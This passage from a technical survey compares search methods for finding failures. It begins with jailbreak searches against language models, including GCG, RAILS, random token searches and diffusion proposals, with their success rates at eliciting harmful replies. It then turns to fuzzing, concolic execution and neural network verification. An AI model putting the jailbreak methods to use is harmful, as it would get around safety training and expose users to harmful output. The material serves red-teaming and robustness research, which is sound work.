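The two comparisons also measure different things. In the jailbreak test, a classifier judges the model's whole reply, so a method can succeed without reaching the lowest loss. The full version of RAILS exploits this by saving the prompts it tries, selecting some with low losses and others from different stages of the search, and using a classifier to choose among them. This raised its success rate to about 80 percent. GCG could use the same selection procedure, but the comparison gave it only one prompt per request.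 The 42 percent is therefore the fairer figure for random proposals, because the 80 percent also reflects the benefit of choosing prompts by the real goal.

Rando and Vaiter (2026), in *On the Hardness of Junking LLMs*, removed the request as well and searched for 100 apparently meaningless tokens that would by themselves start a harmful reply. Their search takes each position in turn, tries five random tokens, and keeps the best if it lowers the loss. In 100,000 evaluations it tries 1,000 tokens per position, about 3 percent of a 32,000-token vocabulary. They report a high success rate on widely used models of about 7 billion parameters. The task needed longer token sequences and more evaluations than ordinary suffix searches, which fits the idea that an explicit request makes the search easier. They did not run GCG with the same budget, so their result shows that random search can work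 but not how much a gradient would have helped.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found gradient attacks on language models less reliable than other kinds of search.

### Predicted gradients and other proposals

Another way to test the gradient's contribution is to replace it with an approximation that takes less compute. Ciosek and colleagues trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations partway through a forward pass. They used the prediction to choose GCG's candidates but still tested those candidates exactly.

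| Model and request set | GCG, exact gradient | GCG, predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, HarmBench | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The success rates were similar, and the attack ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast. The attack evidently doesn't need an exact gradient when exact tests follow, but it may still need gradient information, because the formula was learned from real gradients. Ciosek and colleagues also tried random suffixes, which succeeded on only 5.9 percent of the HarmBench requests for Qwen2.5-3B and 8.1 percent for Llama-2-7B. Those were single random strings with no search, so the result doesn't show how well GCG would work with random candidates.

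The speed gain is surprisingly large, because removing the backward pass should save less than 1 percent of the computation if a step tests 512 candidates. These runs may have tested far fewer candidates per gradient, or backward passes may be slower in practice than the operation count implies. The formula has to be trained for each model and type of prompt, so the approach suits running many attacks.

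*Greedy Coordinate Diffusion* (Turbal, Metevier and colleagues, 2026) takes candidate tokens from a diffusion language model, which can fill in a missing token using the text on both sides. The search tests some of these candidates on the target model and keeps the best. With up to an hour per request, it succeeded on 97.9 percent of 48 harmful requests to Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 68.8 percent for GCG. On Llama-3-8B, it succeeded on 85.4 percent and GCG on none.

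The diffusion search and GCG differ in more than the source of their proposals. The diffusion search writes an 80-token prompt and uses other models to choose the final prompt from several candidates, while GCG adds a suffix to a fixed request. The target models had also been compressed to 4-bit numbers. Without the compression, GCG's success rate on Llama-3-8B rose from 0 to 25 percent, and Turbal and colleagues suggest that compression made its gradient estimates less accurate. If so, a tester who runs GCG on a compressed model may miss failures.

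*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) avoids running the model during the search. The models were small transformers trained on sequences of 0s and 1s. Some sequences came from flipping a coin with an unknown bias, so a prompt of mostly 1s leads the model to expect more 1s. The method first samples from the model to estimate which hidden processes it has learned. It then works out which of these would produce the desired output and builds a prompt that points to them. The search still follows a gradient, but it is the gradient of a simplified objective rather than of the transformer.

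On a task with only 64 possible prompts, the new method usually found one of the best three, while the prompts GCG found had an average rank between 5 and 16. Testing all 64 would have guaranteed finding the best one. GCG did better on another task, where the prompts were 50 symbols long and the goal was balanced brackets. Its best prompts gave a success probability of 0.61, compared with about 0.02 for the new method. The new method also depends on knowing the form of the hidden processes, which nobody knows for a full-sized language model.

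The amount of work per step varies enormously between these searches:

| Search | Source of proposals | Work per step |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, default settings | Gradient | 1 gradient and 512 tests |
| ADC, per starting point | Gradient | 1 gradient and 1 test |
| BEAST, in the Gemma experiments | Model's predictions | Up to 4,096 tests |
| Rando and Vaiter's search | Uniform random draws | 5 tests |
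| Diffusion search | Diffusion model | About 64 tests, plus runs of the diffusion model |
| Baker and colleagues' search | Samples collected beforehand | No model runs, after 10 million forward passes to collect the samples |

Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare these methods. BEAST finishes a ten-token prompt in ten steps, while Rando and Vaiter's search takes 20,000 steps but uses only about two and a half times as many tests. The budget for Baker and colleagues' initial sampling would cover roughly 12,000 GCG steps on their 50-symbol task, so the sampling is worthwhile only if a tester reuses the samples for many goals.

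## Mutating program inputs with coverage feedback

A fuzzer gets less information from each run than GCG does, but it can run a program thousands of times a second. Many current fuzzers follow the design of American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a tool by Michał Zalewski that has had no updates since 2017. Its successor, AFL++, is the fuzzer Shafique and colleagues used to test Linux utilities.

AFL repeatedly picks a seed, mutates it and runs the program on the result, using edge coverage to decide which inputs to keep. It needs an instrumented program, in which the compiler has added code to record which edges each run takes. After each run, AFL compares this record with those of all earlier runs. If the mutated input did something new, AFL adds it to the queue of seeds, which at first holds only the tester's files. Otherwise AFL discards it. AFL puts inputs that cause a crash or a hang into separate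 folders.

### The edge map

AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of the original AFL that the project now marks as outdated, describes the coverage record as a table of 65,536 counters. Each block of code has a random number. When the program jumps from one block to another, code that AFL adds to the program combines their numbers to select a counter, then adds 1 to that counter. AFL can therefore distinguish runs that visit the same blocks in a different order. For example, a run through A, B, C, D and E includes a jump from B to C, while one through A, B, D, C and E includes a jump from B to D.

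AFL also roughly compares how often the program took each edge, sorting the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more. It treats an input as new if it makes a loop run twice instead of once, but not if it makes the loop run 48 times instead of 47. These counts account for 70 to 90 percent of the inputs in a typical queue.

Two edges sometimes share a counter. This affects 0.75 percent of edges in a program with 1,000 branches and 30 percent in one with 50,000. If a run takes a new edge that shares its counter with one taken in earlier runs, AFL may not detect the new edge and may discard the input.

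### Deterministic mutations and havoc

When AFL first picks a seed, it applies a fixed series of small changes, called deterministic mutations. It flips bits one after another, adds and subtracts small numbers, and inserts values that often cause trouble, such as 0 and the largest possible integer. The seed "hello" has 5 bytes, or 40 bits, so flipping single bits gives 40 new inputs, one of which is "iello". If changing part of the seed never affects the program's path, AFL can skip that part for the rest of the series. This saves roughly 10 to 40 percent of the runs with wordy text formats.

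AFL then moves on to havoc, which applies several random changes at once in random places. Havoc can also insert or delete parts of the file, so it might turn "hello" into "hxllell". Most of the results are useless, but havoc can get past some checks that require two parts of a file to change together. The deterministic series seldom gets past these checks because it makes one change at a time. Later, AFL may splice two inputs from the queue together and apply havoc to the result.

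The choice of seed also matters, because a queue can grow to 10,000 inputs. For each edge, AFL finds the input that reaches it with the best combination of short running time and small file size. From these it assembles a favoured set that still covers every edge, usually a fifth to a tenth the size of the queue. While any favoured input has yet to be mutated, AFL skips non-favoured inputs 99 percent of the time.

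Later fuzzers refined these choices. *AFL++* (Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, 2020) describes a fuzzer that includes several of these refinements. One, AFLFast, spends more mutations on seeds whose paths few other inputs take. Another, MOpt, tracks which kinds of mutation have been productive and uses those more often.

### Persistent mode

Restarting a program for every input can take longer than processing the input. AFL reduces this startup time by loading the program once, pausing it before it does any work, and copying the paused process for each run. With fast programs, this usually makes fuzzing 1.5 to 2 times as fast.

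Persistent mode avoids most of the copying as well. The tester writes a harness, a short piece of code that repeatedly calls the part of the program under test, with a new input each time. According to She, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *When Revisiting is Wrong!*, this saves time because a function call replaces the creation of a process, and the input arrives through shared memory instead of a file on disk. The AFL++ developers put the usual speed-up at 10 to 20 times, while Nicolae and colleagues give a range of 2 to 20 times, depending on the program. She and colleagues measured AFL in persistent mode on four programs and found average speeds of 445 to 3,308 runs per second, or 38 to 286 million a day.

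The harness has to return the program to the same state after every input. Otherwise an input may crash the program only because of something an earlier input left behind, and the saved file will not reproduce the crash. To limit such problems, AFL++ restarts the process after a set number of inputs, and its developers suggest starting with 1,000.

### How blind the search is

AFL's documentation calls it a "brute-force fuzzer" with simple guidance from instrumentation. AFL mostly changes bytes without any information about how the program uses them, but it saves inputs that trigger new coverage in a queue and mutates them further.

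AFL++'s description of the original design includes two tests of how much this selection contributes. The program was GNU patch, which applies a list of edits to a text file. One test started from a dummy text file and the other from a valid list of edits. The table shows how many edges the fuzzer reached when it kept different kinds of input:

| Inputs added to the queue | Edges, from dummy text | Edges, from a valid file |
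|---|---|---|
| (Starting file only) | 163 | 717 |
| None (blind fuzzing) | 265 | 1,409 |
| Those reaching new blocks | 1,130 | 1,649 |
| Those taking new edges | 2,070 | 1,734 |
| Those with new edges or new counts (AFL) | 2,597 | 2,040 |

Starting from the dummy text, blind fuzzing added 102 edges and AFL added 2,434, or 24 times as many. AFL added less than twice as many edges as blind fuzzing when they started from the valid file. A valid file already passes the program's early checks, which probably explains much of the difference. But the second test also left out all random mutations, and both tests used a single program.

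AFL keeps every input that triggered new program behavior, whereas GCG keeps only one current prompt. In AFL's tests, fuzzers that evolved a single input to raise its coverage did little better than blind fuzzing. A program may accept several file formats, and one file cannot have all of them, so a search that keeps only its best file has to abandon the other formats.

*Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) started with even less. It ran AFL on a JPEG decoder, and the only seed was a text file containing the word "hello". The decoder rejected this file immediately because its first two bytes were wrong, but AFL still eventually produced valid JPEG images.

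### Guessing a four-byte constant

Coverage feedback works only if partial progress changes the edges a run takes. In an example from Fioraldi (2019), a program reaches its buggy code only if a four-byte number in the input equals 0xabad1dea. The program checks the whole number in a single comparison, so a run takes the same edges whether three of the bytes are right or none are. The fuzzer therefore has to guess all four bytes at once, from 256⁴ (about 4.3 billion) possibilities.

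Suppose the program instead compares one byte at a time, moving on to the next byte only if the previous one was right. Each correct byte leads to a new edge, so AFL keeps the input. If the fuzzer knows where the bytes are, it can try 0, 1, 2 and so on for the first byte, and it reaches 171 on the 172nd trial. It keeps that byte and starts on the second. The other three bytes take 174, 30 and 235 trials, for a total of 611. Any constant of this length takes at most 4 × 256 = 1,024 trials. At a thousand runs per second, that is about one second instead of the fifty days calculated earlier.

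A fuzzer that doesn't know where the bytes are needs more trials. In a file of 1,000 bytes, setting a random byte to a random value gets the next required byte right once in 256,000 attempts on average. Four bytes take about a million attempts, or 17 minutes, if the fuzzer always mutates the input that has made the most progress. (NEUZZ also steps through byte values, and it uses a gradient to choose which bytes to change.)

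A programmer known as laf-intel automated the splitting in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016). The tool, also called laf-intel, rewrites comparisons during compilation, so it requires the source code. It breaks comparisons of long integers into comparisons of single bytes and does the same for many text comparisons in which one text is fixed. It also splits conditions such as "greater than or equal to" into separate tests for "greater than" and "equal to".

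The earlier program crashes only at 1000, whose bytes are 0, 0, 3 and 232. After the rewriting, 900 (0, 0, 3, 132) gets further than 600 (0, 0, 2, 88), although both take the same edges in the original program. But 999 (0, 0, 3, 231) gets no further than 900, and 1024 (0, 0, 4, 0) does worse than 900, although it is much closer to 1000. Branch distance would rank 999 first, then 1024, then 900.

### Copying the answer from the comparison

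A fuzzer can often avoid guessing the value a comparison requires, because the program has to load that value to compare it with the input. *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019) presents a fuzzer that uses this by recording both sides of every comparison during one slow run. If one side also appears in the input, the fuzzer replaces it there with the other side.

Suppose the input is "TestSeedInput" and the program requires the first eight bytes to be "MAGICHDR". Redqueen detects the program comparing "TestSeed" with "MAGICHDR", finds "TestSeed" in the input, and tries "MAGICHDRInput". It also tries values one higher and one lower, in case the comparison was an inequality, and allows for common conversions, such as storing the bytes in reverse order. Guessing all eight bytes at once could take 1.8 × 10¹⁹ trials, and guessing them one at a time could take 2,048.

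The recorded value may appear in many places in the input. For example, "ZZZZZZZZ" matches at 25 positions in an input of 32 Zs. Redqueen therefore replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones without changing the program's path, after which most values match in only one place. This usually takes a few hundred runs, so for a single four-byte constant in a known position, Redqueen saves few runs over trying bytes one at a time. But the replacement doesn't have to be repeated for each comparison along that path.

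Redqueen can also handle many checksums, which are numbers stored in a file so that a program can detect damage. The program computes the correct checksum and compares it with the stored one, so Redqueen can copy the correct value from the comparison into the file. Because almost any mutation would make the checksum wrong again, Redqueen disables the check while it fuzzes. When it finds an interesting input, it repairs the checksum and runs the original program to confirm that the input still does something new.

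This doesn't help with the earlier toy hash, where the program crashes if the hash of x equals 3,463. Neither 3,463 nor the hash of x appears in the input, so Redqueen has nothing to replace.

Aschermann and colleagues ran Redqueen and several other fuzzers for ten hours on each of eight programs from GNU binutils, a set of tools for handling program files. Redqueen reached the most code in all eight. Another fuzzer, laf-intel, fell behind on one program because it could rewrite two standard functions for comparing text but the program used a third. Redqueen doesn't need to recognize particular functions, because it records the data passed to any function that might be comparing two texts.

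AFL++ includes both techniques. Fioraldi and colleagues also made its version of Redqueen less likely to retry a comparison it had failed to get past, because some comparisons look solvable by copying but aren't.

### The cost of continuing

When a fuzzer stops finding bugs, the simplest response is to run it longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied what this achieves. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. They also ran it on 25 programs with known vulnerabilities, and ran AFL on six others, mostly for 96 hours. The experiments took more than four years of processor time in total.

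They found that each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, whether they counted crashes, vulnerabilities or newly covered code. On the OSS-Fuzz programs, a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the number of machines explained more than 98 percent of the variation. If each doubling finds one more bug, finding ten more takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many machines. A twentyfold speed-up from persistent mode is equivalent to just over four doublings.

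Böhme and Falk explain this with a simple model. If a random input triggers bug i with probability pᵢ, the expected number of different bugs found in n runs is

S(n) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering one bug, a 1 in 2,000 chance of triggering the next, 1 in 4,000 for the one after that, and so on. After a million runs, the fuzzer has probably found most of the bugs with a probability above one in a million and few of those far below it. Another million runs lower that boundary to one in two million, which adds about one bug. The rule depends on the probabilities being widely spread. If every bug had a probability of one in a million, a million runs would find 63 percent of them and five million would find over 99 percent.

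In one of Böhme and Falk's examples, a company that has stopped finding bugs starts fuzzing with 100 times as many machines and finds five more bugs. They estimate that doubling the number of machines again has about a 15 percent chance or less of finding another. But a hundredfold increase is about 6.6 doublings, so their rule predicts an average of 0.75 bugs per doubling. The 15 percent appears to come from dividing one bug, instead of five, by 6.6.

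They also report that finding the *same* bugs again gets faster in proportion to the number of machines. They modelled 512 machines by dividing the recorded times by 512, rather than running them, which cut the time to expose one set of vulnerabilities from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute. The proportional speedup therefore follows from the method. The method also assumes that the machines share every new seed instantly. In a preliminary trial, 32 fuzzers with separate queues scaled little better than 32 fuzzers without coverage feedback.

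The pattern was less regular for the six programs they tested with AFL. On Wireshark, which analyses network traffic, the equivalent of 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than the equivalent of 8. On libxml2, which reads XML files, coverage suddenly began to rise faster late in the run. Böhme and Falk extended that run to 90 days and found two phases, each close to a straight line but with different slopes. A tester who extrapolated from the first phase would have expected too little. (Good–Turing estimates, covered later, address the related question of how likely the next input is to reveal something new.)

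The exponential increase in work applies to a tester who keeps using the same fuzzer. When Böhme and Falk asked other researchers for comments, Cornelius Aschermann, one of Redqueen's developers, replied that better mutations and feedback can reduce the work of finding a particular bug by orders of magnitude. For example, splitting the comparison with the four-byte constant reduces the search from 2³² possibilities to at most 2¹⁰ trials, which gives the same speedup as doubling the number of machines 22 times.

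### Fuzzing in 2025 and 2026

Coverage-guided fuzzing is still standard practice. A 2026 course at the University of Virginia teaches persistent mode and harnesses that test one part of a program at a time, because testers often want many millions of runs. Böhme and Falk reported in 2020 that Google was fuzzing on more than 25,000 machines and had found about 16,000 bugs in Chrome and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects. A harness reaches only the code it calls, so a new one can expose bugs that the old ones would never find. Google has used language models to write harnesses in OSS-Fuzz since 2023. Even heavily fuzzed software still has bugs to find. *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, an article by the security vendor AISLE, gives the encryption library OpenSSL as an example.

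## Solving path constraints in programs and in networks

Redqueen gets past a comparison by copying the required value into the input, which works only if the program compares the input more or less directly. Suppose a program reads two whole numbers, x and y, and crashes only if 2x + 3 equals 17 and y is greater than x. Copying 17 into the input doesn't help, and if the numbers have 32 bits, random guessing would take billions of runs. But it is easy to solve the two conditions and find that x must be 7 and y can be any larger number, such as 8.

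Symbolic execution automates this reasoning. It runs the program on unknowns instead of numbers, so if the program doubles x and adds 3, the result is the formula 2x + 3. Each branch adds a condition on the inputs, and the conditions along one path form its path constraint. A constraint solver then looks for inputs that satisfy all the conditions.

Concolic execution, whose name combines "concrete" and "symbolic", collects the conditions during an ordinary run. In this example, it could proceed as follows:

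1. Run the program with x = 5 and y = 2. The first test fails because 2x + 3 is 13, so record the condition 2x + 3 ≠ 17.
2. Negate that condition and give the solver 2x + 3 = 17. It returns x = 7.
3. Run the program with x = 7 and y = 2. The first test now passes and the second fails, so record 2x + 3 = 17 and y ≤ x.
4. Keep the first condition, negate the second, and solve again. The solver returns x = 7 and y = 8, which crash the program.

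This takes three runs and two calls to the solver. The solver can also show that a path is impossible. If the program then tested whether x is greater than 10, no input could pass all three tests, so the tool could drop that path. A fuzzer can't rule the path out and might keep generating inputs to reach it.

### DART, SAGE and KLEE

*DART* (Godefroid, Klarlund and Sen, 2005) describes an early concolic tool that starts with random inputs and then steers the program down other paths. The tool reads the program's interface from the source code and generates a test driver, so the tester doesn't have to write one. It detects crashes, failed assertions and runs that never end.

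Microsoft's SAGE starts from a well-formed file. As Godefroid, Levin and Molnar explain in *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing*, it records the program's run on that file, collects the conditions on the input and negates them one by one, so a single run can produce many new inputs. Molnar's slides, *Whitebox Fuzzing*, illustrate this with a program that compares four input bytes with "b", "a", "d" and "!". If the first input is "good", negating each condition separately gives "bood", "gaod", "godd" and "goo!". Repeating the process on these inputs produces "bad!" in the fourth round. A coverage-guided fuzzer could also find "bad!", but it would have to guess each byte.

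Microsoft ran SAGE on hundreds of large Windows applications between 2007 and 2013, using more than 500 machine-years. Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar report in *Billions and Billions of Constraints* that SAGE found a third of the bugs that file fuzzing exposed during the development of Windows 7. This is strong evidence that solving constraints works on large commercial programs, but it doesn't show what ordinary fuzzers would have found with the same computation.

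KLEE, which Cadar, Dunbar and Engler presented in 2008, uses symbolic execution without following a particular concrete run. When a branch could go either way, KLEE follows both sides and keeps a separate path constraint for each. They ran it on all 89 stand-alone programs in GNU Coreutils, the basic command-line tools of many Unix systems. Its tests covered on average over 90 percent of the lines in each program, well above what the developers' own tests covered.

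Running a line is often not enough to make it fail, as in the earlier example of 100/(x − 7). Symbolic execution has an advantage here because a tool that reaches the line can use the solver to check whether x − 7 could be zero on this path. The solver either supplies x = 7 or shows that the earlier conditions rule it out.

### Too many paths, and conditions too hard to solve

A program with thirty independent branches has 2³⁰ paths, or about 1.07 billion. At one second per path, trying them all would take 34 years. Covering both sides of every branch may take only two runs, if the second takes every branch the opposite way from the first. But some failures occur only for a particular combination of branches, and two runs would probably miss them.

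Loops multiply the paths further. If a program loops over the bytes of a file and branches on some property of each, a 100-byte file allows 2¹⁰⁰ paths, and each extra byte doubles the number. Sen, one of DART's developers, described this growth as a primary challenge in applying concolic testing to larger programs.

Godefroid proposed a partial remedy in *Compositional Dynamic Test Generation*, which is to test a program's functions separately and combine the results. If the thirty branches are in three functions with ten branches each, the functions have only 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 paths in total. The tool summarizes each function and reuses the summary wherever the program calls that function. The solver then has to handle larger formulas, so the method shifts some of the work to the solver.

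A single condition can also be too hard for a solver. For example, the hashes used in security have no known shortcut for reversing them, and a solver is no better at it than other methods. The earlier toy hash defeated both branch distance and Redqueen, but a solver can reverse it. Multiplying the target hash, 3,463, by 8,967 and dividing by 10,007 (the hash's divisor) leaves a remainder of 1,000, which is the crashing input.

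Concolic execution can sometimes work around a hash by using values from the real run, much as Redqueen repairs checksums, but it still can't find an input that produces a given hash. External libraries cause a similar problem, because the tool has no formula for the result of code it can't analyse. It can reuse the value the library returned, but it misses inputs for which the library would return something else.

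Hybrid fuzzers call the solver only when mutation gets stuck. Driller, which Nick Stephens and colleagues introduced in 2016, runs AFL until it stops finding new coverage, uses concolic execution to find an input that gets past the next check, and passes that input to AFL. On 126 programs from a hacking competition, Driller crashed 77 and AFL alone crashed 68.

QSYM, a hybrid that Insu Yun and colleagues introduced in 2018, makes the concolic part faster by analysing only the instructions that depend on the input. If a whole path constraint is too hard to solve, QSYM solves just the last condition and lets the fuzzer check whether the result is useful. In the opening example, solving only "y is greater than x" might give x = 0 and y = 1, which fails the first test. Trying such an input takes the fuzzer very little time.

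### Descending on branch distance with Angora

A search can also reduce the branch distance numerically, without a formula for the program. *Angora* (Chen and Chen, 2018) does this with gradient descent. The fuzzer selects a branch that no input has taken and treats the calculation leading to it as a black-box function. To make a smaller than b, for example, it lowers a − b below zero.

Angora first runs the program once with taint tracking, which labels every input byte and follows the labels through the program's calculations. This shows which bytes affect the chosen branch. Taint tracking is slow, but later runs can skip it and change only those bytes.

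In one of Chen and Chen's examples, a program reads 1,024 bytes and then two whole numbers, i and j, and tests whether i² − 2j is greater than zero. Angora uses taint tracking to find that only the last eight of the 1,032 bytes affect the result, and it infers that these eight bytes form two four-byte numbers. The grouping matters because adding 1 to the highest byte of a four-byte number changes the number by 16,777,216, which is too large a step to give a good estimate of the slope nearby.

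Angora has to make f = 2j − i² negative to pass the test. Suppose it starts from i = 3 and j = 10, where f is 11. Raising i to 4 lowers f to 4, a change of −7, and raising j to 11 raises f to 13, a change of 2. These changes are the finite differences from the first section. A step of size 1 against the gradient (−7, 2) leads to i = 10 and j = 8, where f is −84 and the program takes the new branch. Angora used three runs to compute the gradient and a fourth to test the new input.

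Finite differences are practical here, unlike for images, because most conditions depend on only a few bytes. Descent can also handle formulas that are hard for a solver. Chen and Chen give the example of a long polynomial in x that approximates a logarithm. Its value rises steadily with x, so the search can follow the slope.

Angora fails where branch distance gives no slope. A small change may also send the program down another path before it reaches the chosen branch, so Angora cannot measure f. It then tries a change in the opposite direction, and if that fails too, it treats the slope as zero. If every slope is zero, it starts again from random values.

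Chen and Chen tested Angora on LAVA-M, a set of four utilities with inserted bugs that only particular input values trigger. Angora and AFL each ran for up to five hours per program on one processor core. The figures for Steelix, a fuzzer that looks for partial matches with required values, come from its developers' five-hour runs.

| Program | Listed bugs | Angora | Steelix | AFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
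| uniq | 28 | 29 | 7 | 9 |
| base64 | 44 | 48 | 43 | 0 |
| md5sum | 57 | 57 | 28 | 0 |
| who | 2,136 | 1,541 | 194 | 1 |

Some of Angora's totals exceed the number of listed bugs because it triggered 103 bugs that LAVA's creators had inserted but could not trigger themselves. Bugs that depend on particular values suit Angora, so its lead on ordinary bugs should be smaller. Chen and Chen also tested eight widely used programs. In five of them, Angora found a total of 175 distinct crashes and AFL found 41. Angora differs from AFL in several ways, including a more detailed measure of coverage, so these totals don't show how much gradient descent contributed. Taint tracking alone should help a great deal, since even a random search can use it to find which bytes to change.

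### Floating-point constraints

Programs store most fractions as floating-point numbers, which have limited precision. A solver that treats them as exact can miss inputs that satisfy a constraint in the program, or report inputs that don't. No real number satisfies x + 1 = x, but x = 10¹⁶ does in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic because the added 1 is lost in rounding. The equation x · x = 2 has an exact solution, √2, but no 64-bit floating-point number gives exactly 2 when the program squares it. Solvers can model the rounding precisely, but this makes the formulas much larger.

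XSat, which Zhoulai Fu and Zhendong Su introduced in 2016, replaces such a constraint with a function that is zero when the constraint holds and positive otherwise. It then minimizes the function by trying random moves and improving each one locally. Each evaluation uses the computer's own arithmetic, so it includes the rounding. If XSat reaches zero, it can confirm the solution by substituting it into the constraint.

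A search can fail to reach zero even when a solution exists, so failure does not prove that there is none. For x · x = 2, the search would get within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the target and stop improving, much as it would if it had narrowly missed a solution. A complete solver could prove that this equation has no solution. XSat and Angora therefore cannot prove that a path is impossible, but they bring gradient-style search to programs without the surrogate that NEUZZ trains.

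### A network's paths

Many neural networks can be divided into paths in the same way. Their neurons often use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU acts as a branch that is on if its input is positive and off otherwise, and each pattern of on and off units is a path. Along a given path, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so its output is a linear function of its input.

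Consider a network with one input and two ReLUs:

f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − 2·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose an output above 0.9 counts as a failure. At x = 0 both units are off, so the gradient is zero and a gradient search can't move, much as in gradient masking. A solver can examine each pattern separately:

| First unit | Second unit | Range of x | f(x) | Where f(x) > 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x ≤ 1 | 0 | Nowhere |
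| On | Off | 1 < x ≤ 2 | x − 1 | 1.9 < x ≤ 2 |
| On | On | x > 2 | 3 − x | 2 < x < 2.1 |
| Off | On | None | – | – |

The failing inputs are those between 1.9 and 2.1. A gradient search would also find them if it restarted from almost any point above 1, so this failure doesn't really require a solver. But if only an output above 1.1 counted as a failure, the solver could prove that no input fails, because the same table shows that f never exceeds 1. A gradient search would keep stopping at x = 2 without showing that no other input gives a higher output.

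### Reluplex

The number of activation patterns grows as quickly as the number of program paths. A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. The paper's algorithm, also called Reluplex, is designed to delay choosing patterns until necessary.

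It extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. Reluplex treats the input and output of each ReLU as separate variables, lets them disagree temporarily, and repairs the disagreements one at a time. Suppose we ask it for an x between 0 and 3 at which f(x) is at least 0.95:

1. Start at x = 0. The inputs to the two units are −1 and −2, their outputs are both 0, and f is 0, which is too low.
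2. Raise the first unit's output to 0.95, which raises f to 0.95. Now the first unit is inconsistent, because an input of −1 should give an output of 0.
3. Raise that unit's input to 0.95 as well, which requires x = 1.95. The second unit's input becomes −0.05, so its output of 0 is still correct.

The values now satisfy every constraint, so x = 1.95 is a solution. The zero gradient at the starting point didn't matter, because the algorithm worked backward from the required output. If repairs to one unit keep failing, Reluplex considers two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. If every case leads to a contradiction, no failing input exists.

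Katz and colleagues applied Reluplex to 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs, while earlier specialized tools had handled only networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. The team proved, for example, that the networks always output "no conflict" when another aircraft is far enough away, and never output it when that aircraft is close and on a collision course.

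### Branch and bound

Most leading tools now use branch and bound. They compute bounds on the network's output over a region of inputs, and if the bounds rule out a failure, they are done with that region. Otherwise they split the region, or split a ReLU into its on and off cases, and repeat the process on each part.

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) stays below 1.1 for every x from 0 to 3. The first unit's output lies between 0 and 2 and the second's between 0 and 1, but these ranges only show that f is at most 2 − 2 × 0 = 2. This bound is too high because it combines the first unit's value at x = 3 with the second unit's value at x = 2. We can complete the proof by splitting the range at x = 2. From 0 to 2, the second unit is off and the first is at most 1, so f is at most 1. From 2 to 3, both units are on and f is exactly 3 − x, which is also at most 1.

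The best tools bound each unit's output with sloping lines, because constant bounds don't capture how the units vary together. For a ReLU whose input lies between −1 and 2, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 is a valid lower bound. α,β-CROWN, the leading tool, uses gradient ascent to find the slopes that give the tightest final bound. Gradients are safer here than in a search for failures. Because every allowed slope is valid, a bad gradient step can make the final bound too loose to be useful, but it can't make the proof wrong.

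### The 2026 verification competition

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a test of 13 tools on 30 sets of tasks. Each of the 3,618 tasks specified a network, a region of inputs, a property and a time limit. These were some of the sets:

| Network | Parameters | Tasks | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
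| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | Safe advice in specified situations |
| Sentence filter | 4,000 | 1,080 | Same label throughout a region around a sentence |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000–680,000 | 69 | Predictions nearly satisfy physical limits |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | Same label if pixels change by up to 1/255 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | Same label after small pixel changes |
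| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | Same label if between one and all pixels change slightly |

VGG-16 has 138 million parameters, but handling a network that large is not routine. VGG-16 accounts for only 18 tasks, some of which allow just one pixel to change, while the tiny sentence filter accounts for almost a third of the main track.

α,β-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track tasks. It proved 1,982 properties and found failing inputs in the other 1,182 cases. Close behind was Vibecheck, with 3,108. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

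SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry, runs a PGD attack and then tries to prove the property using linear bounds, without any splitting. It found 1,007 failing inputs, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, 27 percent as many. Ordinary gradient search was therefore nearly enough to find the failures in these tasks, and the more elaborate methods mattered mainly for proofs.

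α,β-CROWN still runs out of time on harder tasks. To prepare one set, its designer ran the tool for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 tasks involving image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. It left about 5 percent undecided. One CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 83.5 percent of unaltered images correctly, and the tool proved that 66.0 percent of all images would keep their correct label under any pixel changes of up to 2/255. Another 6.6 percent were undecided, so the classifier's true accuracy under attack was between 66.0 and 72.6 percent. AutoAttack can give only an upper bound on this accuracy.

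### What a proof covers

A completed proof covers every input in the specified region, including those no search would try, but it applies only to that network, region and property. A proof that no pixel change of up to 2/255 alters a label does not cover a change of 3/255, a rotation or a different photograph. Likewise, the ACAS Xu proofs cover the networks' advice but not whether the aircraft's sensors supply the correct inputs.

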